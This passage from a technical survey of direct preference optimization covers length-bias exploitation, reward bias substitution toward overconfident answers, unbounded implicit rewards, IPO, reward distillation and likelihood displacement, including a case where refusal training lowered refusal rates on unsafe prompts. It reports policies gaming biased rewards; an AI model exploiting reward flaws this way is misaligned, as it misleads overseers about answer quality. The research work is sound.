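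A small preference for length in the labels had become a large one in the policy. Park and colleagues then looked for the bias in the implicit reward. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's answers, so a test on held-out pairs would have missed the bias. But length explained 30 to 46% of the reward's variance on answers sampled from the policy.

Part of that correlation comes from how the implicit reward is calculated, as a sum over an answer's tokens. On the policy's own answers, each token adds on average β times the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for that token, which is never negative. Longer answers therefore tend to have higher implicit rewards even if the policy has learned nothing about length, so the doubling of answer length is firmer evidence of exploitation than the correlation.

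It is also unclear how much of the doubling comes from the labels, because *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the DPO loss is itself sensitive to length. Its modified loss shortened answers by 10 to 40% and improved performance. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) still shows a DPO-trained model answering simple questions at great length, with meaningless repetitions.

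Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues repeated the regression of implicit reward on length for every model size and checkpoint. Length explained much more of the variance in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and more at small KL divergences than at large ones. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity or a limited KL budget relies first on simple features. Length is hard to blame for the whole rise and fall in win rate, because it mattered most close to the reference model, where win rates were still improving, and the decline came at larger KL divergences.

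### Penalizing length

Park and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They subtracted α|y| from the reward, where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, and repeated the DPO derivation. The loss on a pair becomes

−log σ(z + α(|y_w| − |y_l|)),

where z is again the margin in implicit reward. Take α = 0.05 and a preferred answer that is 20 tokens longer than the other. The pair starts with a lead of one point, and its weight in the first update drops from 0.5 to 0.27. If the preferred answer is 20 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. DPO then learns less from choices that length could explain and more from choices made in spite of it.

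The length penalty worked well on the dialogue data. The standard run at β = 0.1 reached its best win rate within the first 10% of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the reference model's. After that, only length and KL divergence grew. The penalized run kept improving over two epochs and finished with a higher win rate than the standard run, answers about half as long, and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues think the standard run peaked early because it quickly exploited GPT-4's bias toward long answers and then failed to learn subtler qualities.

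When Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model on TL;DR summarization with the same penalty, however, the win rate still rose and then fell. The penalized policy did better once they corrected for length, but worse than the standard one at small KL divergences. They concluded that the penalty changes the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but does not reduce overoptimization, and might make it worse.

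The form of the length penalty helps explain this. It changes the reward from r to r − α|y|, which removes an error only if the error is proportional to length. Any other errors in r remain, and a policy with a loose KL penalty can still move far enough to exploit them. The experiment does not show which other features the policy exploited.

In a 2026 reanalysis, Lamparth and colleagues point out that on TL;DR at β = 0.05, the win rate fell from about 0.56 without the penalty to about 0.45 and 0.44 at the two penalty strengths. Park and colleagues called the change statistically insignificant. Lamparth and colleagues seem right to count it as significant, because with 256 samples per policy, a drop of 11 points is about 2.5 standard errors. However, each setting was a single training run, and a judge biased toward long answers would score the shorter summaries lower even if they were just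 as good.

### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth and colleagues call it reward bias substitution when correcting one bias redirects optimization to another. In their main demonstration, which uses a separate reward model, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several answers to a prompt against one another. They subtracted λ points per 100 tokens from each answer's reward and did four training runs for each λ. They tested the trained models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions on which the models also had to state their confidence.

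| λ | Mean length (tokens) | MMLU accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 188 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 170 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.84 |

The penalty shortened the answers, and the multiple-choice results showed no problem. On open questions, however, the policy became less accurate and more confident, and its stated confidence became less predictive of whether an answer was right. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at the level of the original model, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the change.

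Lamparth and colleagues explain the shift through hedging. Reward models tend to score confident answers highly, and a length penalty discourages hedging further. This explanation is less well established than the harm. They did not check whether the reward came to rely more on confidence among the policy's answers, and stated confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by fifteen, with a wide 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.52 at λ = 8.

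A simplified version of their mathematical model shows how substitution can happen. Every answer has two features, length and confidence, which are normally distributed under the reference model with mean zero and variance one. Their correlation is −0.5, since longer answers hedge more. The proxy reward is length plus confidence, and β is 1. The optimal policy then shifts each mean by that feature's own weight in the reward plus the correlation times the other feature's weight, so both means move to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Removing length from the reward lowers mean length to −0.5, as intended, but doubles mean confidence to 1. Confidence rises even though its own reward has not changed, because the reward for length had been partly offsetting it.

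The calculation uses only the formula for the optimal policy, so it also applies to ideal DPO. Lamparth and colleagues note that, with exact optimization, the length penalty of Park and colleagues changes the optimal policy for a reward r̂ into the optimal policy for r̂ − α|y|. This is the same kind of correction as in the GRPO experiment. In practice, DPO training may not reach that optimum, and Lamparth and colleagues ran no DPO experiment that tracked confidence, so substitution under DPO remains a prediction.

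Testing the prediction requires sampling answers from policies trained with and without the correction, then comparing their quality and any features the correction did not target, such as confidence or flattery. Scores on a fixed set of answers cannot replace this comparison. Lamparth and colleagues construct four cases that differ only in the reference model and have identical scores on a fixed set, even when the scorer knows the true reward. The correction improves the policy in two cases and makes it worse in the other two, and in each pair only one policy shifts to another bias. Their proof extends to DPO if someone edits the implicit reward after training. They expect the same result for penalties built into the loss, like that of Park and colleagues, but have not proved it. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough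 to rule out such a shift.

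## Pairs labeled once: why the implicit reward grows without limit

More labels would not remove a bias toward long or confident answers, but having too few adds a separate error. Most preference pairs are labeled only once, so the data show that one person preferred one answer but not how often other people would agree. Under DPO's loss, the best fit to a single label is an infinite difference in implicit reward between the two answers.

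### From label counts to odds

Suppose several people compare the same two answers and a share p of them prefer the first. If z is the first answer's lead in implicit reward, the average loss on the pair is

−p log σ(z) − (1 − p) log σ(−z).

This is smallest where σ(z) = p, so the fitted lead is z = log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of winning. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that the best prediction for any pair is its log-odds, which are infinite when p is 0 or 1.

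If an answer wins 8 of 10 comparisons with another, its implicit reward is higher by ln 4, or 1.39. The implicit reward is β times a log-ratio, so the policy has to multiply the reference model's odds between the two answers by 4^(1/β). That factor is 4 at β = 1, but about a million (4^10) at β = 0.1. At that β, the factor is about 4,800 for 7 wins and 3.5 billion for 9, so changing the result of one comparison in ten changes the odds by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

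When a response wins 10 comparisons out of 10, no finite lead in implicit reward minimizes the loss, whatever β is. The loss keeps falling as the lead grows, from 0.13 at a lead of 2 points to 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10.

The labels on a pair can all agree even when people don't. If 80% of people would prefer one answer, three labels will all favor it 51% of the time, and ten labels will all favor it 11% of the time. A single label is always unanimous, and 20% of the time it favors the answer that most people like less. DPO then fits the data best by making that answer's implicit reward infinitely higher than the other's.

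The lead grows slowly in practice, because a pair's weight in the gradient shrinks as its lead grows. If gradient descent could adjust the lead freely, each further point would take about 2.7 times as many updates as the one before. The size of the lead therefore depends on when training stops.

### When the penalty stops binding

An infinite lead makes the KL penalty ineffective, as *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out. With a finite lead, β controls how strongly the policy favors the winning answer. If the lead is ln 4, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the factor by which the policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the winning answer over the losing one from about a million to about a thousand. With an infinite lead, the optimal policy gives the losing answer zero probability at every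 β, because always giving the winning answer incurs only a finite KL penalty, which cannot offset an infinite reward.

They demonstrated this with three possible answers, a, b and c, and three labels: a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. They trained a small policy with one adjustable parameter per answer for 18,000 steps, ten times at each of several penalty weights. Under DPO, the policy always converged on answer a, however strong the penalty. They expect a related problem to be much more common in real data. DPO drives an answer that never wins a comparison toward zero probability, and in a small dataset many answers appear only once and lose.

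Contradictory labels across different pairs can also keep the rewards finite. If a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, the best fit gives all three the same score. In general, when every answer has its own freely adjustable score, the best scores are finite only if a chain of wins leads from each answer to every other. A prompt with two answers and one label has no chain from the loser back to the winner.

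Theoretical work often excludes the problem by assumption. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026), which derives finite-sample guarantees for a cautious version of DPO, considers only policies with finite log-ratios and assumes that the loss attains its minimum. Wills and colleagues assume that the true log-odds are finite and clip the model's scores to get their finite-sample bounds.

### The same infinity in two-stage RLHF

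A separate reward model alone doesn't solve the problem. It minimizes the same logistic loss, so if it can score every answer freely, it fits a single label by making the gap between the winning and losing answers' rewards infinite. The optimal policy for this reward never gives the losing answer.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove in an appendix that if some finite reward minimizes the loss, ideal DPO and ideal two-stage RLHF produce the same policy, even if the labels do not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

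For example, suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, each 80% of the time. The order is consistent, but the Bradley–Terry model would require A to beat C 94% of the time, because A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Wills and colleagues measure this kind of mismatch by summing the log-odds around each triangle of answers, and they show that a larger model cannot remove it. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the best compromise scores A 0.97 above B and B 0.97 above C. This predicts 73% for the neighboring pairs and 87% for A against C. Those scores are somewhat wrong but finite, and both methods arrive at them.

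Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reward models underfit in practice because developers regularize them, which keeps their scores finite. DPO, in their account, loses this protection because it skips the reward model. The explanation is plausible, but their experiments compared DPO only with their own alternative and included no reward model.

Underfitting has to be substantial to help. Suppose a reward network stops training when the preferred answer leads by two points. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy for that reward still multiplies the preferred answer's odds by e^20, or about 485 million. Raising β to 0.2 reduces this to about 22,000, so the penalty works again. A DPO run that stops at the same implicit lead gives the same odds, so both methods can use early stopping. But two-stage RLHF lets developers choose the reward network's size, regularization and stopping point separately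 from the policy's.

Real networks also pool information across pairs. Suppose 1,000 pairs have one label each, and the politer answer wins 800 times. A model that could detect only politeness would give the politer answer a lead of ln 4, the same lead it would fit to a single pair labeled many times with the same 80% split. If the model could distinguish every pair, it could fit each label separately, with an infinite lead for each preferred answer. Reward networks and policies fall between these extremes, and both can move toward fitting each label separately if training continues long enough.

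Reward models therefore need their own remedies. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) trains the reward model for an epoch, updates each label using the probability the model now predicts, and repeats. If the label is 1 and the model predicts 0.6, moving the label halfway gives 0.8, and the loss is again lowest when the preferred answer's score leads by ln 4. Rarely seen answers have little effect on the model, so their labels soften before their scores can become extreme.

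### IPO and its fixed margin

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO to keep the penalty effective when labels are unanimous. They replaced the Bradley–Terry score with the probability that an answer is preferred to another drawn at random from the distribution that produced the data. This probability lies between 0 and 1, so the scores of two answers can differ by at most 1.

Suppose there are two answers, equally likely in both the reference model and the data, and everyone prefers the first. Against a randomly drawn answer, the first is compared with itself half the time and wins the other half. If a tie counts as half a win, its chance of winning is 0.75, and the second answer's is 0.25. The optimal policy gives the first answer a probability of 51% at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. DPO's optimum gives it 100% at all three values.

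To train on labeled pairs without estimating these chances, IPO uses a squared loss. Let h be the amount by which the policy has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the other one, relative to the reference model. The loss on a pair is

(h − 1/(2β))².

The target comes from counting every pair in both orders. With the preferred answer first, the regression target for h is 1/β, and with the order reversed it is 0. The average of the two squared errors is smallest halfway, at 1/(2β). (The summarization experiments, in which IPO overoptimized less than DPO, used a target of 1/β, which only changes the scale of β.)

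At β = 0.1 the target is 5, so when a pair's labels are unanimous, the odds of the preferred response are multiplied by e^5, about 148. When labels on the same pair disagree, they pull h in opposite directions, and the loss is lowest at h = (2p − 1)/(2β).

| Wins out of 10 | Factor on the odds, DPO | Factor on the odds, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 58 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 4,800 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 1.0 million | 20 |
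| 9 | 3.5 billion | 55 |
| 10 | no finite value | 148 |

Both columns use β = 0.1, but the same β does not mean the same strength in the two methods. At a larger β, DPO's entries would be less extreme, except for the last, which would not change.

A drawback of IPO's fixed margin is that, if each pair has one label, a pair on which nearly everyone agrees gets the same target as a pair on which people are almost evenly split. IPO also constrains only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. As *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, this does not keep each answer's probability near the reference model's, so both can fall together while probability moves to answers outside the data.

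Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, found an odder consequence. Suppose the data contain two labels, one ranking A above B and the other ranking B above C. With a target of 5 for each pair, IPO puts A ahead of C by 10 in log-odds. Adding a label that ranks A above C shrinks this lead to 6.7, even though the label is further evidence for A, because the new pair also has a target of 5. The smaller lead is the right one for IPO's objective, which assumes that the data include all pairs of answers in proportion. The lead was too large before because the data didn't include the pair of A and C. Real datasets rarely include every pair, so IPO's leads are finite but may differ from those its objective is meant to produce.

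### Distilling a reward model into the policy

Fisch and colleagues also prove that, for a whole dataset, every global minimum of the DPO loss has an infinite implicit-reward gap on every pair, for any β. They assume that no answer appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each answer. Changing β can change how fast the gap grows during training, but not its limit. To reach a minimum, the policy must give the losing answers zero probability, but it can give the preferred ones any probability above zero, so even the preferred answers can become very unlikely.

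The assumption of separate parameters is extreme, but they argue that it is more realistic than it looks, because datasets have only one or a few labels per pair and policies have billions of parameters. The assumption ignores that a real network pools information across similar pairs, which can keep its rewards finite, at least early in training.

Their remedy brings the reward model back without reinforcement learning. They first train a reward model r on the preference pairs and use it to score the answers in the dataset. They then train the policy with the loss

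(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − z)²,

where z is y₁'s lead over y₂ in implicit reward. If the reward model scores two answers 2.1 and 0.9, the policy's target is a lead of 1.2, and a larger lead raises the loss. This is called distillation, because one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. IPO is the special case in which the target lead is the same for every pair. Distillation instead takes a target from a model that has compared information across pairs.

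If the data cover every possible answer, minimizing this loss gives exactly the optimal RLHF policy for r. Distillation therefore reproduces any errors in r. To limit this, Fisch and colleagues also trained policies to maximize their worst-case gain over the reference model across a set of reward models. In practice, the policy matches the closest reward model in the set, and an added KL term penalizes the policy for giving too little probability to the reference model's answers.

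They tested the methods on the TL;DR summarization data with PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. An "oracle" reward model relabeled all the pairs and later scored the results, so the labels and the evaluation used the same standard. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. In the full relabeled data it won 61% of the time, so the sets with low percentages misleadingly favored short summaries. They trained on each set for 160,000 examples, or more than five passes, and used validation data to select models.

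When longer summaries won at most half the time, every method that used distillation beat both DPO and IPO, and the set of reward models generally did best. Its five models were trained on subsets with different length biases, and the policy often matched a model whose bias was opposite to that of the policy's own training data. Building this set required knowing which bias to vary. A set of different checkpoints of one reward model brought no gain.

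On Anthropic's helpfulness data, where the researchers had introduced no bias, the differences almost disappeared. A Gemini model judged the answers. The policy distilled from several reward models beat the reference model 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO. Against DPO itself, it won 49.7% of comparisons and lost 46.9%. The policy distilled from one reward model won 48.2% of its comparisons with DPO and lost 48.2%.

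The experiments support distillation for biased data, but they are weaker evidence that unbounded rewards caused DPO's worse results. Fisch and colleagues also tested DPO with an added KL term, which has a finite optimum in their simplified analysis, and it showed no benefit over the distillation methods. If unbounded rewards were the whole problem, adding the KL term should have mostly fixed it. The reward model probably also helped in another way, such as by generalizing better from the same pairs.

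### Does the equivalence depend on the reference model's ranking?

Yang and colleagues concluded that DPO matches RLHF only if the optimal RLHF policy ranks the preferred answer first. The three-answer example contradicts this claim, and single labels also explain how they reached it. To argue that the methods diverge when the condition fails, they count only labels for the preferred answer. But when the condition holds, they argue that the RLHF optimum fits the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which requires the less popular answer to win some of the time.

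The argument for divergence never uses the assumption that the condition fails. The change in loss depends only on the true reward gap and the amount of widening, because the reference model's preference cancels out. The same steps would therefore imply that DPO departs from RLHF even when the condition holds, which contradicts the other half of the proof.

A numerical example separates the effect of ranking from the effect of label counts. If people prefer A to B 80% of the time, A's true reward lead is 1.39. With β = 0.1, the optimal RLHF policy raises the log-odds of A over B by 13.9. If the reference model starts at −20, the optimum is −6.1, so the policy still favors B and the condition fails. With many labels, 80% of them for A, the DPO loss is also smallest at −6.1. Widening the implicit reward lead from 1.39 to 2.39 raises the loss from 0.50 to 0.57. With a single label for A, the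 same change lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.09.

If the reference model starts at 0 instead, the RLHF optimum becomes 13.9 and ranks A first, so the condition holds. All four loss values stay the same, because they depend only on A's lead in implicit reward. DPO still agrees with RLHF given many labels and still has no finite optimum given one, so agreement depends on the labels rather than the ranking. In the proof by Yang and colleagues, RLHF also gets the true reward while DPO gets one label. A fully flexible reward model trained on that label would also give A an infinite lead, and its optimal policy would rank A first.

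Their practical concern still holds, because a policy that starts out strongly favoring the less preferred answer may continue to favor it. If the reference log-odds of the preferred answer over the other are −50 and β is 0.1, the preferred answer's implicit reward is already 5 higher when the policy makes the two equally likely. By then the pair's gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.007, so training may well stop before the preferred answer becomes the more likely one.

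Yang and colleagues estimate that the optimal RLHF policy would misrank 45.5% of the pairs in a dataset for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. This figure depends on their reward scale. They report an average shift in log-odds of 0.20, which corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the preferred answer would then win 50.5% of the time. A reward gap of 1 would shift the log-odds by 10, which is still small compared with the standard deviation of the reference model's log-odds, 47, so the share of misranked pairs would probably remain large.

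They also deliberately weakened the reference model by fine-tuning it on the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained on the remaining pairs. After correcting for length, DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of everyday requests, was 15% to 17%, while their own method, constrained preference optimization (CPO), reached 24% to 28%. CPO subtracts a positive margin from the preferred answer's lead inside the DPO loss, so the pair keeps a larger gradient weight. The result is good evidence that DPO depends on its reference model, but the experiment didn't test RLHF, whose KL penalty would have used the same poor reference model. Like DPO's loss, CPO's keeps falling as the lead grows, so a pair with one label still has no finite optimum.

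## Answers outside the data: what the DPO loss leaves undetermined

Repeated labels can keep one answer's lead over the other in a pair finite, but that lead fixes only the ratio between their probabilities, not their total. Any probability the pair loses goes to other answers, most of which appear nowhere in the data.

### A third answer that nobody compared

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives a minimal example. A prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. One label ranks A above B, another ranks B above A, and no pair contains C. The DPO loss is lowest when A and B have equal implicit rewards, which means the policy keeps the reference model's ratio between them. Suppose the reference model gives the three answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

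| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Almost nothing on C | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Almost everything on C | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 1.54 |

All three policies minimize the loss, although the last one nearly always answers C, which nobody has judged. At β = 0.1, its implicit reward for C is only 0.6 points higher than for A and B.

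The same freedom exists in any dataset. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues write each preference pair as a vector with one entry per possible answer: +1 for the preferred answer, −1 for the other, and 0 everywhere else. A second vector holds the policy's log-ratio, log(π / π_ref), for every answer. The dot product of the two vectors is the preferred answer's lead in log-ratio, and the loss depends only on these leads. A change to the policy's vector therefore does not affect the loss if its dot product with every pair's vector is zero. These changes make up the null space of the data. The null space is vast because a dataset has perhaps 100,000 pairs, while there are 10^470 possible strings of 100 tokens.

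The DPO loss stays the same if the probabilities of both answers in a pair fall by the same factor, or if the probability of an unlabeled answer rises. Making both changes at once, so that the probabilities still sum to one, moves probability from answers in the data to answers outside it without changing the loss. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues prove that, under a condition they illustrate with conflicting labels, infinitely many minima of the loss put probability on unlabeled answers. This condition is easy to meet in the setting of their proof, though they consider it harder, because the probabilities of both answers in a pair can always be lowered by the same factor. The conflicting labels in their example only give the loss a minimum at a finite lead of one answer over the other.

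They also trained small networks to see where training moves probability. A recurrent network moves through a tree by picking one of three actions at each step, as a language model picks the next token. The network first learned to imitate three paths through the tree, then trained on a single preference between two of them, using DPO, IPO or SLiC at β = 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5. Under all three losses, a substantial share of the probability moved to paths outside the pair, often to only a few of them, and the probability of the paths in the pair could fall a lot.

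The DPO results varied between runs, even at the same β, and in one run the preferred path kept much of its probability. This variation is expected from a loss with many minima, but it means the experiment shows what can happen, not how often. The experiment also used only a single pair, which is a deliberately extreme shortage of data.

### The same gap in two-stage RLHF

A separate reward model trained on the same two labels has the same problem. Its loss is lowest when A and B have equal scores, whatever C's score is. If A and B both score 0 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives C a probability of 0.06% when C's score is −0.6, 20% when it is 0, and 99% when it is 0.6. The one-to-one match between policies and rewards implies that every DPO minimum in the table corresponds to one of these reward models.

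Two-stage RLHF and DPO differ in how training settles on one of the solutions. In two-stage RLHF, reinforcement learning samples C and weighs the reward network's extrapolated score for it against a KL penalty that includes C. If C scores badly, its probability falls. DPO never samples C, so C's probability changes only as a side effect of updates on A and B.

This helps only if the score for C is reasonable. Song and colleagues concede that two-stage RLHF fails in the same way if the reward model can give an unseen answer an unlimited score. They consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalize rewards. If every score lies between −R and R, they prove that the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/β. DPO's loss implies no such limit and has no equally natural place to impose one. But the limit is loose. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, it is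 20 nats, which allows a policy that always gives an answer with a probability of one in 485 million under the reference model.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO can make the preferred answer less likely even when every label is correct. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The average log-probability of the preferred answers falls during training even as the loss decreases. Displacement is benign if the probability moves to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

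"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" shows that DPO can make the preferred answer less likely even when the answer is a single token. In its experiments, each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree in one token. Each model was first trained for one epoch to imitate the preferred tokens, then trained with DPO on a single prompt, and this was repeated for ten prompts. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the gain went to other spellings of "yes". The preferred token also lost probability under IPO and in models that had skipped the imitation stage.

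The cause is how a language model computes probabilities. The network turns the text so far into a vector h, then scores each token z in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of h and the token's own vector W_z. A softmax turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities. A DPO step moves h in the direction W_preferred − W_other, which raises the logit of any token whose vector points that way, whether or not the token is in the pair.

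In an invented example, each answer has a two-dimensional vector whose first number stands for disagreement and whose second stands for plainness: (2, 1) for "No", (3, −1) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes". "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 2). Adding this difference to h changes the logit of "No" by 0, "Never" by −5 and "Yes" by +4. If the probabilities were 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, they become 0.13, almost 0 and 0.87. The log-odds of "No" over "Never" have risen by 5, which lowers the DPO loss, but the most likely answer is now "Yes". This happens because "Never" expresses stronger disagreement than "No", so moving h away from "Never" also moves it toward agreement.

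Displacement requires answers to share parameters. If each answer had its own separately adjustable logit, a small gradient step on one pair would always raise the preferred answer's probability. The null space makes displacement possible, but whether it happens depends on the geometry of the network.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how similar a model's internal representations of the two answers are. They call it the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

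CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²,

where H_w and H_l are the sums of the vectors h over the positions in the preferred and the other answer. The derivation treats these vectors as freely adjustable, which they are not in a real network, so the score needed a test. They sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labeled answers, by CHES score, took groups of 512 at five points in the ranking, and trained on each group separately. The higher the group's score, the more the preferred answers lost probability. In the low-scoring groups they gained. Two simpler measures, the number of edits separating the answers and the similarity of their final vectors, did not predict displacement.

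### Fewer refusals after training to refuse

Displacement made two chat models refuse unsafe requests less often when Razin and colleagues trained them to refuse. For each request in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts, they sampled two answers from the model and labeled a refusal as better than compliance. If both answers were of the same type, they used a reward model to pick the better one. On the training prompts, DPO cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts fell similarly.

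The models already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of prompts both sampled answers were refusals. Training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another very similar one, and compliant answers became more likely. No label favored compliance over refusal, and helpfulness was not part of the objective. The answers were also sampled from the model being trained, not from another model.

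Later work mostly supports this account and adds to it. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that after one gradient step on one pair, the preferred answer and answers with a similar meaning gained probability, while unrelated answers barely changed. This spillover could cause displacement when many pairs interact. A theorem in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests that the displaced probability goes especially to outputs that were already likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports a measured shift toward answers outside the data.

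Once displacement starts, it tends to continue. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked individual preferred answers over four epochs of DPO. Of those whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.63% became less likely again in each of the next three. The share was 4.21% under SquaredPO, a modified loss that strengthens the penalty on a preferred answer as its probability falls, pulling that probability back toward its reference value.

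Displacement matters most when few answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point about mathematics and reasoning, where several earlier studies found that DPO lowered performance. If a problem has one correct result, probability taken from a correct solution is likely to go to a wrong one.

But the preferred answer's probability can also fall when training works as it should, for example when the best answer is missing from the data. Song and colleagues describe three answers with two features each: (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Only the first two appear in pairs. The reward weights as printed make the unseen answer the worst of the three, which contradicts their conclusion, but swapping the weights gives the case they intended, with true rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. A model whose reward is linear in the features learns from the pairs that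 the second answer's reward is 4.5 points higher than the first's, so it correctly gives the third a reward another 4.5 points higher. With a uniform reference model and β = 1, both labeled answers fall from 33% to about 1% or less, and the best answer rises to 99%.

In a simulation by Song and colleagues with 100 answers and 16 features, both DPO and reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best answer, which was not in the data, while the preferred answers in the data became less likely. They then ran DPO on 500 answers that shared no features, only half of which were labeled. The average probability of the unlabeled answers also rose, but the data contained no information about whether they were good.

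### A penalty computed on the wrong answers

The KL penalty in the objective that DPO is derived from can't be relied on to stop such drift, because the KL divergence depends on the policy's own answers and DPO doesn't sample any.

Nguyen and colleagues show what DPO has in its place. Let ρ be the preferred answer's lead in log-ratio, before multiplication by β. Near the start of training, where ρ is close to zero, the DPO loss is approximately

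log 2 − (β/2) E[ρ] + (β²/8) E[ρ²].

The middle term favors a larger lead, and the last one penalizes large leads in either direction. If both answers in each pair came from the current policy, the gradient of E[ρ²] would be proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence. This is true at the first step if the reference model generated the pairs, because the policy still equals the reference model. As training changes the policy, the pairs stay fixed, so the two gradients are no longer proportional. In a four-answer simulation, they pointed in nearly the same direction when β was large, but they diverged when β was small and could even point in opposite directions.

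The three-answer table is an extreme case. A and B have equal log-ratios in every row, so ρ is zero and the squared term contributes nothing, even when the KL divergence is 1.54 nats. Nguyen and colleagues go further and argue that, on old data, the squared term pushes down both labeled answers, but they consider only one part of its gradient. The other part cancels it whenever all the labeled answers shift together, so the term is better described as allowing a common fall than as causing one.

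Song and colleagues used this gap to prove that DPO needs global coverage. Their counterexample has three answers, and the reference model gives the third a probability of zero. Suppose training leaves the implicit rewards of the first two answers too low by a small amount ε. The optimal probabilities of these two answers sum to one, so the policy's probabilities for them sum to e^(−ε/β), and the third answer gets the remainder. With β = 0.1, the third answer gets 9.5% if ε is 0.01 and 63% if ε is 0.1.

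Because the reference model never gives the third answer, the KL divergence is infinite and the penalized objective is −∞. This can happen at any level of accuracy on the labeled answers short of perfection. An actual language model gives every string some probability, so the divergence is finite. If the reference probability of the third answer were one in a billion and the true rewards of the other two were equal, a policy that gave this unjudged answer 9.5% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 1.7 nats.

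Their remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the policy. These samples need no labels or reward model. On TL;DR summarization with Pythia 2.8B, HyPO raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats. It still did worse than PPO, which Song and colleagues suggest may be because a separate reward model generalizes better.

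### A stronger penalty for rare answers

Even a correctly computed KL penalty can be too weak. Suppose a policy gives a 1% probability to an answer whose probability under the reference model was one in a million. This adds only 0.09 nats to the KL divergence. But data sampled from the reference model almost certainly contain no label for that answer, so its estimated reward could be badly wrong.

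Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replace the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence. It depends on the coverage coefficient

C(π) = E[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where the average runs over the policy's own answers. The answer in the example adds 100 to this coefficient. C(π) is useful because it shows how far errors can grow when a reward learned on reference answers is applied to the policy's answers: the average error is at most the square root of C(π) times the mean squared error on the reference answers. A typical error of 0.1 can grow to 0.2 when C(π) is 4, and to 2 when it is 400.

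Their method, χ²-preference optimization (χPO), changes one function in DPO. With u = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), DPO's implicit reward is β log u, and χPO's is

β(u + log u).

χPO also clips the difference between the two rewards, but the loss is otherwise the same. For small u, the logarithm dominates, and DPO and χPO behave alike. For large u, the new term dominates, so the reward needed for a high ratio grows in proportion to the ratio. If true rewards range from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal DPO policy can multiply an answer's probability by up to about e^10, or 22,000. Under χPO, the limit is around 11, up to a constant factor.

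The Huang and colleagues guarantee compares the trained policy π̂ with any other policy π′. With n preference pairs and a suitable β, the shortfall in expected true reward is, with high probability, at most a constant times

V · e^(2R) · √(C(π′) · log(|Π|/δ) / n).

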